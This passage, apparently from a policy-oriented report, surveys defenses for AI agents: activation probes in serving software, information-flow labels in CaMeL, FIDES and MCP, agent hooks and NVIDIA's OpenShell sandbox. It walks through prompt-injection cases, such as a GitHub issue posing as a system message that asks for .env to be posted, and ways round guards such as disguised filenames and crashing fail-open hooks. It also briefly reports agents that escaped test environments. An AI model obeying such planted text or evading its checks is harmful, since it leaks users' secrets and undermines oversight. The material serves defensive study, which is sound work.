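Companies that run open-weight models have the activations on their own machines, but they usually run the models with serving software designed for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports that the extension points in this software expose only the model's final output scores for the next token, not the activations in earlier layers. The Undercurrent library, which is open source, works around this limit for vLLM.

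A missing hook can create extra work. vLLM processes many users' requests together and stacks their tokens in one large table. The order of the rows can change at every step, so Undercurrent has to work out each time which row belongs to which request. In some models, vLLM also postpones part of a layer's calculation until the next layer, so a programmer who just copied the layer's output would get the wrong numbers and no error message.

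Undercurrent depends on undocumented parts of vLLM, much as early antivirus products depended on the internals of Windows. It supports only version 0.28, and Khatri has validated it only with the model running in a single worker process. Users must also turn off CUDA graphs, a feature that speeds up generation by replaying recorded GPU operations. Khatri measured the probes' slowdown only with a small, old model on a laptop CPU, where eight probes added about 2.7% to the time for each token. The percentage could be higher on a GPU, which generates tokens much faster.

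Reflection AI provides better figures. Its researchers integrated their probe into both vLLM and SGLang, and measured the cost in SGLang with Beam running on four GPUs and 64 users at once:

| Setup | Loss of total output | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe shares the model's GPUs | 4.8% | The typical wait for the first token rises from 288 to 385 milliseconds |
| Probe has its own GPU | 0.6% | A fifth GPU |

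Adding a fifth GPU makes the output per GPU about 20% lower than without a probe, so sharing is more efficient unless the extra GPU can serve several models. In both setups, users receive each token only after the probe has scored it. A probe's overhead is therefore higher in practice than the arithmetic suggests, but 5% is still small compared with the overhead of running a second language model over everything.

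Undercurrent also includes an example server that returns the probe's verdict along with the model's reply, in an OpenAI-compatible format. A gateway could read that verdict and block the reply without receiving the activations. Older text-based middleware could therefore act on the verdict, as long as whoever runs the model also runs the probe.

### Why probes have spread slowly

Nobody seems to have counted the companies that run probes. There can't be many outside the large AI developers, because the open tools for running probes on a busy server are so new.

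Trade secrecy mostly explains why vendors of closed models don't expose activations, which would help competitors copy a model and let attackers study its defenses. Vendors could still offer scores from their own probes, and secrecy alone explains less well why this isn't a standard feature.

A probe works only with the model it was trained on, which is another obstacle. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as tied to one version of a model. A company that switches models every few months can keep its text filter but has to retrain and retest its probe. It can reuse the labeled conversations, which are probably the most expensive part. Large developers update their models often and use probes anyway, so retraining is manageable for them. It is a bigger problem for a company with no machine learning staff, especially since Undercurrent comes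 without trained probes.

Demand may also be weak. The probes from Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI are meant to detect people who misuse the model to build weapons or hack computers, which mainly worries companies that offer a powerful model to the public. A shop with a customer service assistant worries more about prompt injection and embarrassing replies.

Such a shop would also save little by replacing a text classifier with a probe. Suppose it handles 10,000 requests a day with 2,000 tokens each, and a small classifier costs five cents per million tokens. Checking everything costs a dollar a day, so the probe would save less than $400 a year, which is less than a day of an engineer's time costs in some places.

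The lack of hooks made probes harder to install. vLLM and Llama Guard both came out in 2023, but the integrations from Khatri and Reflection AI date from November 2026. An earlier one existed for Kimi K3, but according to Alfano and colleagues, its developers did not release it openly. In the meantime, a company could add a text classifier to its open-weight model in an afternoon, while adding a probe meant modifying the serving software. People who waited for OpenSSL's QUIC functions were in a similar position.

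However, vLLM and SGLang are open source, so nobody needed a maintainer's permission to write the missing code. Undercurrent is about 10,800 lines long, which is manageable for a small team. If many companies had wanted probes in 2024, someone would probably have written a public version sooner. Weak demand may therefore partly explain why the hooks were missing, even if their absence also slowed adoption.

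Little evidence suggests that text filters stopped companies from adopting probes. The serving software lacked the hooks that probes need because its developers focused on speed, and Anthropic and Google both added probes to text classifiers they already used. Filters may still have reduced demand for probes by making companies feel safe.

The new integrations should help tell these explanations apart. If many companies that run open-weight models start using probes in 2027, the missing hooks were probably the main obstacle. If few do, even with trained probes available for the popular models, weak demand is the more likely explanation.

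## Defenses that need to know where data came from

Information-flow control works with any model, including closed ones, but it needs a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. An agent usually loses this information when it joins everything into one prompt.

### How labels work

Each piece of data gets two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, which mostly depends on whether an outsider could have written it. The confidentiality label records who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest label of its inputs:

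- It is trusted only if every input is trusted.
- A person may read it only if that person may read every input.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. An agent is answering Alex's emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Anything the agent writes after reading both emails can be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

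The rule is cautious, since the reply to Marco might not mention sales at all. But nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so the answer gets the strictest label on anything the model read.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic policies. The first lets an agent take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if everything that led to the decision is trusted. The second lets it send data only to people allowed to read that data. The model can't influence the check, so an attacker who fools the model still can't get a forbidden call through.

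These rules would severely limit an ordinary agent. Once an email assistant has read one message from a stranger, for example, its whole conversation is untrusted, and it can't take a consequential action for the rest of the session. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

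Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) splits the work between two models and an interpreter, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email and wants it sent to Bob:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, summarizes it, looks up Bob's address and sends the summary there.
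2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To get the summary, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. The interpreter stores its answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of each value's sources and permitted readers. Before the summary goes out, a policy function receives the tool call, its arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call.

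An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program already exists, but it can still change a value. If the user had asked to send the summary to an address given in the email, an attacker could supply a different one. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the email, so a policy can block its use.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defense. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all of the benchmark's attacks.

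CaMeL did worse in a later rerun reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which reports better results for another system. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded. Two of them involved a request to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a loop that could call any tool the file specified, which recreated inside CaMeL the kind of vulnerable agent it was meant to replace.

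CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than text filters, partly because writing a program takes longer than writing a single tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove what a plan might leak, and suggests a simpler language built for the purpose. The separation can also fail when several agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants an instruction in a database, and the privileged model of a separate email agent reads it directly.

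### FIDES hides only what would restrict the agent

FIDES chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES puts the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data, for example to forward three emails to a colleague.

Other tasks depend on the content of the data. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any email proposes a meeting. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no and show the main model only that answer. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a choice among eight options carries three, so an attacker who controls the answer can pick an option but can't write a new instruction. A second query extracts the date and names into a variable that goes straight to the calendar tool. The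 attacker can still get a bogus meeting added to the calendar but can't trigger a bank transfer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They left out these restricted answers, which few of the tasks needed. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an agent with no defense, 21 times against FIDES with its policies off, and 0 times with the policies on.

An ordinary agent with the same policies was equally secure. The advantage of FIDES is that it can still do more of its work, as the completion rates with OpenAI's o1 model show:

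| Type of task | No defense | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 96% | 38% | 56% |
| Slack messages | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

FIDES fails at more than a quarter of the work that the undefended agent completes, a loss that Costa and colleagues call modest. Some of these failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. A version that asked the user for approval instead of refusing could recover many of these tasks. Better models also help, since FIDES averaged only 50% with GPT-4o, which often mixed up the variables. Both models are old, so the loss may well be smaller today.

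FIDES reduced the agent's task completion less than the Protect AI classifier did in the original AgentDojo study, although the two studies used different setups.

However, the labels in the FIDES test were unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real developer doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text, so must either mark more fields as untrusted, which blocks more tasks, or risk missing a field that an attacker uses.

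### What the labels can't stop

FIDES guarantees confidentiality only for direct flows of data, a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose an agent posts a public comment only if a secret file contains a certain word. The comment may be harmless, but anyone who sees it learns something about the file. Preventing this would mean banning almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret, so Costa and colleagues accept the leak as a practical compromise.

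Labels also don't make text true. A malicious email can tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and one AgentDojo attack makes the agent rave about a particular place to visit. Neither involves a forbidden action, so FIDES lets the text through with an untrusted label that an application could show to the user. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems leave much the same cases unsolved, and treats these cases as a limit of information-flow control in general.

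### A GitHub issue that asks for a secret file

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports, or "issues", on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post comments.

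An attacker opens an issue about a build that fails on macOS. Below the ordinary bug report is a paragraph posing as a system message. It tells the agent to open `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, and to post the contents as a reply. In Microsoft's code sample, the attack goes like this:

| What the agent tries to do | Labels of everything read so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | None yet | Allowed |
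| Open `.env` | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Post the contents as a comment | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because comments accept only public data |

If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, FIDES would have blocked that too, because the tool for writing files doesn't accept untrusted input. In the sample, a blocked call goes to a person, who can approve or reject it. This works even if nobody recognizes the attack and the model is completely fooled.

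The sample switches off a default setting that hides untrusted text. With that setting on, the main model would receive only a reference to the issue and would never read the fake system message.

The code's rule for posting comments concerns only secrecy. The post's introduction describes a stricter rule, under which the agent can't comment while it has untrusted text in its context. Under the code's rule, an attacker who ignored the secret files could apparently still get the agent to publicly post something harmful, such as a link to malware. The stricter rule would prevent this, but a person would have to approve every reply to a stranger's bug report.

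The most serious limitation Microsoft lists is that FIDES treats data from an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer adds a web search tool and forgets to label it, FIDES treats an attacker's web page like text from the user. OpenSSL's optional name check has a similar weakness. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block a lot of harmless work until developers had labeled all their tools.

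The other limitations are more about convenience. One untrusted issue makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes that issue from the context. The approval prompt doesn't show the user all the labels behind a decision, and the quarantined model can answer only one question at a time.

FIDES needed no new kind of hook because its code runs before and after each tool call, and it carries its labels in a general-purpose field for extra properties. CaMeL is harder to add to an existing agent because it replaces the loop in which the model chooses its next step.

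### MCP describes tools, not the data they return

A developer can label the tools they wrote themselves, but many agents get their tools from other companies through MCP. Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to describe each tool with four optional hints, which the Model Context Protocol blog explains:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
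| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

If a hint is missing, the client (the program that connects the agent to the server) should assume the worst, which is the opposite of the default in FIDES. But the hints are attached to the tool, so a tool that reads GitHub issues has the same four hints whether it returns a colleague's note from a private project or a stranger's post from a public one.

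Clients must also treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server, since a malicious server could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The final version lets each client decide how much weight to give the hints.

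A year later, many servers still supplied no hints, and no client displayed them when asking a user to approve a call. So putting a security feature into the standard doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

The hints can still support crude labels. Microsoft suggests treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. A client can do this without any change to the server.

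### The proposal from GitHub and OpenAI

In November 2025 Sam Morrow of GitHub proposed labels for the data itself in SEP-1913, which Robert Reichel of OpenAI later joined as co-author. Under the proposal, a server could mark a result as sensitive, private or drawn from the open world, record where it came from, and flag signs of malicious activity. The labels would accumulate as the agent worked, and sensitivity could rise but never fall. A client could then refuse to pass private data to a tool that communicates with outsiders.

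Spahr-Summers's objection to the hints is also the main objection to these labels, because the server would write the labels too. MCP's maintainers argue that a feature that is useful only if the server's claims are true should be enforced elsewhere, for example by a sandbox or network controls.

This objection seems weaker for data than for tools. In the GitHub attack, the server is trustworthy, and the attacker is a stranger who wrote an issue. GitHub's server reliably records who wrote the issue and whether the project is public, which is the information the client needs. A client can also treat everything from an unknown server as untrusted, whatever labels the server attaches.

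The maintainers also want to know what a client would do differently with each new annotation. They suggest first trying ideas in `_meta`, MCP's existing field for extra information. Microsoft and GitHub have done this. GitHub's server can now mark content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted. These labels are only a rough guide to trust, since an employee may paste a customer's message into a private issue.

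GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, can enforce these labels only for some of GitHub's own tools, and only if the user turns on an experimental feature. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to results from other servers. For each tool, someone has to describe the format of its output, write a function that assigns labels and choose a policy.

A `_meta` field can't change the behavior of ordinary clients, which ignore keys they don't recognize. Labels have to be in the standard to work between any client and any server, and SEP-1913 is not close to acceptance. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, listed the proposal as a draft and left open whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. The group behind the charter can only make recommendations. In late November, SEP-1913 was still not on the protocol's list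 of accepted and final proposals.

The next version of the standard is due on March 30, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Proposals for it would have to be final by mid-January, because the new regular schedule sets the deadline two and a half months before a release. SEP-1913 still has to pass formal review and get a reference implementation, so September 2027 is a more realistic date for it, almost two years after Morrow proposed it.

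MCP's maintainers have moved faster on other changes than on data labels. A March 2026 proposal to remove sessions from the protocol became final within months. The change helped MCP serve more users, and the March Model Context Protocol roadmap listed scalability as one of four priorities, along with communication between agents, governance and readiness for large companies. Data labels were not a separate priority.

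### SAMOS puts the labels in a gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a way to enforce labels without modifying the agent. The system, SAMOS, is a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers. Unlike a gateway in front of the model, SAMOS handles each tool call separately, so it can track which tools the agent has used.

SAMOS labels tools, not individual pieces of data. Each tool's developer or an administrator rates the confidentiality of what the tool reads and of where it writes as "high" or "low". They can also list what else the tool needs, such as network access or particular folders. The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each call.

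Ntousakis tested the idea on a known attack against GitHub's MCP server. A user asks the agent to deal with the issues in a public project, and one issue contains instructions to read all of the project author's projects and publish what it finds. Reading the public issues sets the session to "low". When the agent then tries to read a private project, SAMOS blocks it. Microsoft's sample would let the agent read the private data but stop it from posting. Blocking the read is safer, but it prevents legitimate work, such as checking private notes before answering a public question.

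The attack also exposes a weakness of labeling whole tools. GitHub's tool for reading files works on both public and private projects, so neither "high" nor "low" is right for it. Ntousakis suggests splitting it in two or having it report the confidentiality of each file it returns. The second option essentially labels the data, as in SEP-1913.

SAMOS has been tested in only this one case study, so its effect on ordinary work is unknown. It also can't check anything that bypasses the gateway, such as a command the agent runs directly on the user's computer.

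The July 2026 version of MCP removes sessions, which creates another problem because SAMOS relies on tracking them. A gateway now needs another way to tell which calls belong to the same task. Kale's *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) argues more generally that the new version moves responsibility for security from the protocol to developers and the systems at each end. Microsoft's prototype already fits this arrangement, since the client tracks the agent's labels and sends them with each call. WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) describes a draft proposal for "interceptors", which could give such checks a standard place in MCP.

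### What the existing interfaces changed

The existing interfaces didn't block information-flow control. FIDES needed only ordinary tool hooks, and Microsoft released it as middleware just a year after the paper. A company with a text filter at its gateway can add FIDES to the agent behind it without removing anything.

The hooks did favor FIDES over CaMeL, which would matter if CaMeL were clearly better, but the evidence doesn't show that it is. Both stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and their completion rates aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and policies.

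MCP has delayed labels that work across companies. Server developers gain little from labeling data until clients use the labels, and client developers have little reason to support labels that few servers send. DNSSEC had the same problem. GitHub could start labeling data anyway because it makes both a server and a client, the same advantage that helped SSH spread.

The labels are delayed because the maintainers haven't agreed on a design. The difficulty of changing installed software doesn't seem to be the cause, since Kale reports that the four main toolkits for building MCP software supported the July version by the end of its first day. QUIC's users waited for OpenSSL in a similar way, but here `_meta` lets companies use labels in the meantime.

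Even with a perfect standard, each company would still have a lot of work to do in deciding which tools may act on untrusted data and who may receive which data, because those decisions depend on the business. Application allowlisting stayed rare largely because it required this kind of work, even though Windows had the hooks for it.

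## Checks on an agent's actions: hooks inside the agent and sandboxes outside it

A coding agent can edit files, install software and run almost any command on a programmer's computer. There are two main places to stop it from doing harm. The agent's own program can run a check before each action, or a sandbox around the agent can limit what any program inside it can do.

### A check before each command

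Anthropic added hooks to Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-2025. Suppose a company wants to keep the agent away from `.env`, the password file in the earlier GitHub example. A programmer writes a short script and registers it as a hook that runs before each tool call. When the model generates a call to run `cat .env`, which displays the file, Claude Code pauses and gives the script the command and the location of the conversation log. The script finds ".env" in the command and exits with code 2, which blocks the call. Claude Code then passes the script's error message to the model, which can generate a different call.

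HOL Guard, Prismor and the research system CAITLYN, all from 2026, build on hooks of this kind. A hook is quick to add, and a check can use the conversation log to compare a command with the user's request.

But the hook receives the text of a command, which may not show what the command does. The command `cat .e?v` also displays the `.env` file, because the shell (the program that runs typed commands) lets a question mark stand for any character. A script that searches the command for ".env" would miss it. A better script would catch this trick, but there are many others, as the makers of web application firewalls have found.

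A bigger problem is that commands start other programs. If an agent had installed one of the poisoned LiteLLM releases, the hook would have received `pip install litellm`, a routine command that most guards would allow. The package itself would have uploaded the stolen credentials, so the upload would never have reached the hook.

### When the check itself breaks

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action stops. Claude Code's hooks, as Anthropic first released them, fail open. A hook that exits with code 2 blocks the action, but with any other error code the user gets a warning and the action goes ahead. A Python script that crashes exits with code 1, so if a hook written in Python crashes while checking a command, the command still runs.

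Cursor, another coding agent, also fails open by default, but developers can turn on a setting that makes a failed hook block the action.

Failing open is often reasonable for a hook that only tidies up code. For a security check, it depends on whether the failures are accidental or caused by an attacker. Suppose a guard crashes on one command in 1,000 and an agent runs 500 commands a day. If the guard fails closed, it interrupts the programmer needlessly about once every two days. If it fails open, one command goes unchecked in the same time, and that command is almost certainly harmless. But if an attacker can influence the agent's commands and finds a character that crashes the guard, they can put it in every malicious command, and a guard that fails open will stop none of them.

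A guard's developers can fix its bugs, but they can't fully control what happens when the guard doesn't respond, because that depends on the agent's program.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* objects more broadly to putting security in the harness, the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and running its loop. Developers want harnesses they can modify, and a harness designed to be modified can't reliably enforce rules against changing it. This is a real weakness if an agent can edit its own settings.

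NVIDIA, which has an alternative to promote, goes too far, though, in claiming that every control at this level still depends on how the model behaves. Ordinary code runs the hook whether or not the model follows its instructions, and the label checks in FIDES work even when an attack on the model has completely succeeded.

### The four parts of OpenShell

That alternative is OpenShell, an open-source runtime (an environment in which agents run). NVIDIA released it on March 16, 2026 (Ellis, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches OpenShell Runtime for Safer Autonomous AI Agents*). It works with existing coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, it consists of a sandbox, a supervisor, a gateway and a policy prover.

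The agent and everything it starts run in the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes the default limits, under which programs can read system folders but write only to the working folder and a folder for temporary files. Everything else is off limits unless the company's policy lists it. The Linux kernel enforces these limits on the file a program actually tries to open, so writing `.env` as `.e?v` doesn't bypass them. However, `.env` is often in the working folder, where the agent can read it by default.

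The sandbox also blocks 21 system calls outright, mostly ones that could help a program escape or read another program's memory. It has no direct network connection, and if it is a virtual machine, it has no network device.

All network requests go to the supervisor, which allows or blocks them and holds the real passwords and access keys. An older version of NVIDIA's documentation places the supervisor inside each sandbox. According to NVIDIA (2026), it now runs completely separately, so an agent that broke out of its own restrictions would still not control it.

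The gateway is a management server that creates sandboxes and sends each one its policy. Despite its name, it isn't a proxy that requests pass through. An administrator can change the network rules while an agent is working, but changing the rules for files and processes requires a new sandbox.

The policy prover uses formal logic to compare a policy with a limit the company has set. Suppose the company forbids its agents to change anything on GitHub, and a developer proposes a policy that gives an agent full access to GitHub's API. The prover can return a specific action that breaks the limit, such as posting a comment. If no such action exists, the prover can prove that too, which is stronger evidence than a few failed requests. But the proof covers only the permissions that the prover models, and it doesn't show whether the company's limit is sensible.

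### One email through the supervisor

Suppose the email assistant from the earlier example runs in OpenShell, and its user asks it to send a summary to Bob. The policy lets one program contact the company's mail service. The request would go like this:

1. The program prepares a request to send the message. It has only a placeholder for the access key, so it puts that in the request. The sandbox passes the request to the supervisor over a private channel.
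2. The supervisor checks the program, the destination and the port against the policy. It also compares the program's file with a hash recorded when the program first ran, and denies the request if the file has changed.
3. The supervisor looks up the destination's network address. It rejects some internal addresses, such as the one where cloud servers get their own credentials.
4. The supervisor decrypts the request. If the policy has detailed rules for the mail service, it checks the type of request and the path, so it can allow reading mail but not deleting it.
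5. If the policy permits this use of the access key, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection.

The placeholder limits the damage if an attacker tricks the agent into publishing it, because it works only through the supervisor and only for approved destinations. This would also help in the GitHub example, provided the company had moved its passwords from `.env` into OpenShell. But everyone then relies on the supervisor's encryption code, as they do with the middleboxes that inspect web traffic.

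None of these steps can detect a false summary, because the request to send it goes from the same program to the same service as a request to send a true one. A policy that allows sending would also let through messages the user never wanted, like the ones in the email contest. A policy could restrict the recipient only if the mail service put the address somewhere the rules can check, such as the path. NVIDIA warns that each permitted destination could be used to leak data.

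So hooks and sandboxes have quite different gaps:

| Action | Hook before the action | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package that uploads credentials | Receives only the install command | Blocks the upload unless the policy allows that server |
| Opening a password file under a disguised name | May miss it | Blocks it if the file is outside the permitted folders |
| Deleting everything in the working folder | Can block it or ask the user | Allows it by default |
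| Sending a stranger an email the user didn't request | Can compare it with the user's request | Allows it if the policy permits sending |

A company can use both, since the agent's hooks still run inside the sandbox. NVIDIA sensibly suggests that when combining them with less reliable checks, a company should let a risk score reduce an agent's permissions but never add to them. For example, if a text filter flags a web page the agent has read, the system could cut off the agent's network access. If the filter rates the page safe, the agent gets no new connections, so an attacker who fools the filter gains no extra permissions.

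### How OpenShell behaves when something goes wrong

NVIDIA writes that a system should move to a safer state, approved in advance, when a control is missing or out of date. OpenShell's defaults follow this principle only partly:

| Situation | Default behavior |
|---|---|
| A program contacts a destination that isn't in the policy | Blocks the request and asks an administrator |
| The file of an approved program has changed | Blocks the request |
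| The kernel lacks the basic file protection | The sandbox doesn't start |
| OpenShell can't apply some of the company's additional file rules | The sandbox may start anyway, with a serious alert |
| A request breaks a detailed rule about its type or path | Logs the violation and forwards the request |

The last row is the most important. A company might write a rule that lets an agent read its customer records but not delete them. Unless someone also changes the enforcement setting, OpenShell will detect and record a deletion but not stop it. NVIDIA recommends starting with this setting to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to blocking. That is good advice, but a busy team may never make the switch.

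A destination may also have no detailed rules. The supervisor then checks which program is connecting and to where, and allows any type of request. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* includes an example that lets the installer `pip` connect to the two sites that host Python packages. With this policy, an agent could have downloaded the poisoned LiteLLM release, but the malware could not have sent the stolen credentials to its own server, which the policy doesn't list.

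According to the older documentation, the supervisor keeps its last working settings if it loses contact with the gateway and can't fetch new ones. This lets agents keep running during an outage, but a permission that an administrator has just withdrawn could remain in force.

Much of the protection therefore depends on the policy, which takes work to write. Someone has to list every destination each agent needs and which programs may use it. An administrator can approve blocked destinations one at a time, but each approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, and people may stop reading requests carefully after seeing many in a day. Similar work kept application allowlisting rare, although agents might be easier to manage than employees if each one does a narrow job.

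### Announced support and measured use

On March 25, nine days after its release, OpenShell had 3,768 stars and 371 forks on GitHub, according to ecosyste.ms. These numbers measure interest better than use, because a star is a bookmark and most forks are personal copies rather than rival versions.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended limits. Some had got out of a test environment to the open internet, and some had gained access to other companies' systems. NVIDIA notes that the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

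On September 28, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a hardware monitor called Sentry. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations were "working with" the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

On December 1, NVIDIA used a stronger word and listed US companies that had "adopted" OpenShell. The ten it named include Databricks, IBM, Palantir and Perplexity. Only CrowdStrike and ServiceNow are on both this list and the earlier one. The other companies on the earlier list haven't necessarily lost interest, since neither list was meant to be complete and SAP, a German company, wouldn't be on a list of US companies.

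A company that has "adopted" OpenShell might run all its agents in it, or might sell a product that connects to it. The most specific example in Mascellino's report is Salesforce, which connected OpenShell to Slack so that people can review an agent's activity there and approve its requests for more permissions. The integration is real, but its existence doesn't show how many people use it. A count of the sandboxes that companies start each day, or of the agents that handle real customer data inside them, would be much more informative.

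The list could still help OpenShell become a de facto standard before many people use it. In Farrell and Saloner's model, developers may stay with an old product because they don't know whether others will switch. Developers who see a hundred companies named in an announcement can expect others to switch, even if those companies have done little so far. A security vendor that expects its customers to use OpenShell has a reason to support it early, and that support makes OpenShell more attractive to customers.

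Better evidence of protection would also help buyers. The figures that NVIDIA highlighted in October measure speed, not how many attacks OpenShell stops. CoreWeave, a cloud company, found that sandboxes started more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera processor as on a leading rival processor, and that agents completed their cycle of work 1.8 times as fast.

An independent test would need to let skilled attackers control the agent and try to escape or leak data. It should also measure how much ordinary work the agent can still complete, and use policies written by typical administrators. A policy written by NVIDIA's own engineers might make OpenShell look safer than it would be in most companies, much as unusually good labels made FIDES look safer in its test.

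### An open license and a design around NVIDIA's hardware

On a generous reading, NVIDIA has given away something useful in OpenShell. Its Apache license lets anyone copy it, change it or put it in a closed product. It runs on common container and virtual machine systems, including on a Mac, and can work with open or closed models from any vendor. If NVIDIA neglected the project or steered it badly, other companies could continue it, as happened with ModSecurity's rules.

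Sentry runs on BlueField-4, an NVIDIA network card with its own processor. In the design NVIDIA (2026) describes, the card is on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. Sentry decrypts the traffic, checks each request against the company's rules and inspects the machine's memory for signs of trouble. NVIDIA says Sentry can cut off an agent within milliseconds.

A monitor on separate hardware has an advantage, because an agent that took over the whole machine still couldn't switch it off. Sandboxes do sometimes fail. In 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit that let programs escape their containers (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). Kerravala points out that such a flaw becomes a risk for the whole industry when nearly every AI system relies on the same code. A flaw in OpenShell would pose the same risk if OpenShell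 became the standard, and the CrowdStrike outage showed how far the effects of one fault in widely used security software can spread.

A company can run OpenShell without Sentry, but NVIDIA's complete reference design runs agents on Vera processors and Sentry on BlueField-4 cards. A buyer who wants the complete design will therefore buy a lot of NVIDIA hardware. Mascellino reports that developers can extend OpenShell to Arm and Intel platforms, but it is unclear from this how much of that work remains to be done.

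Both readings are probably right. A company that sells hardware has good reason to give away software that makes it more useful, and the software can still be good.

OpenShell doesn't currently meet the second condition for lock-in, because it doesn't seem to exclude any stronger defense. The agent's hooks and FIDES's labels work inside it, and it doesn't affect a probe on the model server. It may even make research defenses easier to deploy, since a new monitor could use the supervisor to cut off an agent instead of needing its own way to stop it.

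A company leaving OpenShell could probably translate its policies for another sandbox, since a policy is mostly a list of folders, programs and destinations. A company with hundreds of agents would have to test each one again, though. A company that had bought BlueField-4 cards for Sentry would also have to find another use for them and another monitor that an agent can't reach. If NVIDIA published the connection between OpenShell and Sentry in enough detail, makers of other network cards could offer a monitor that works with OpenShell.

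## Rules, shared interfaces and ways to keep them open

A rule can keep a type of product in use after better alternatives appear, as the payment card standard may do with web application firewalls. Most AI rules in 2026 require a result rather than a specific product, so companies can change their defenses. But companies have to prove the result, and a text filter is easy to show an auditor.

### What the rules ask for

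Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists attacks that developers must guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, but it doesn't name a product to use. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks and reduce the most serious risks.

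Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Article 55. Its examples of safety measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and releasing it in stages. Under the code, the measures should also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, so a weak filter would not be enough if somebody tested it.

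Technical standards may matter more than the Act's wording. If a company follows an official "harmonized" standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching part of the law. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for writing these standards. If one of the standards requires input filtering, companies will have a strong reason to buy a filter and less reason to try other defenses.

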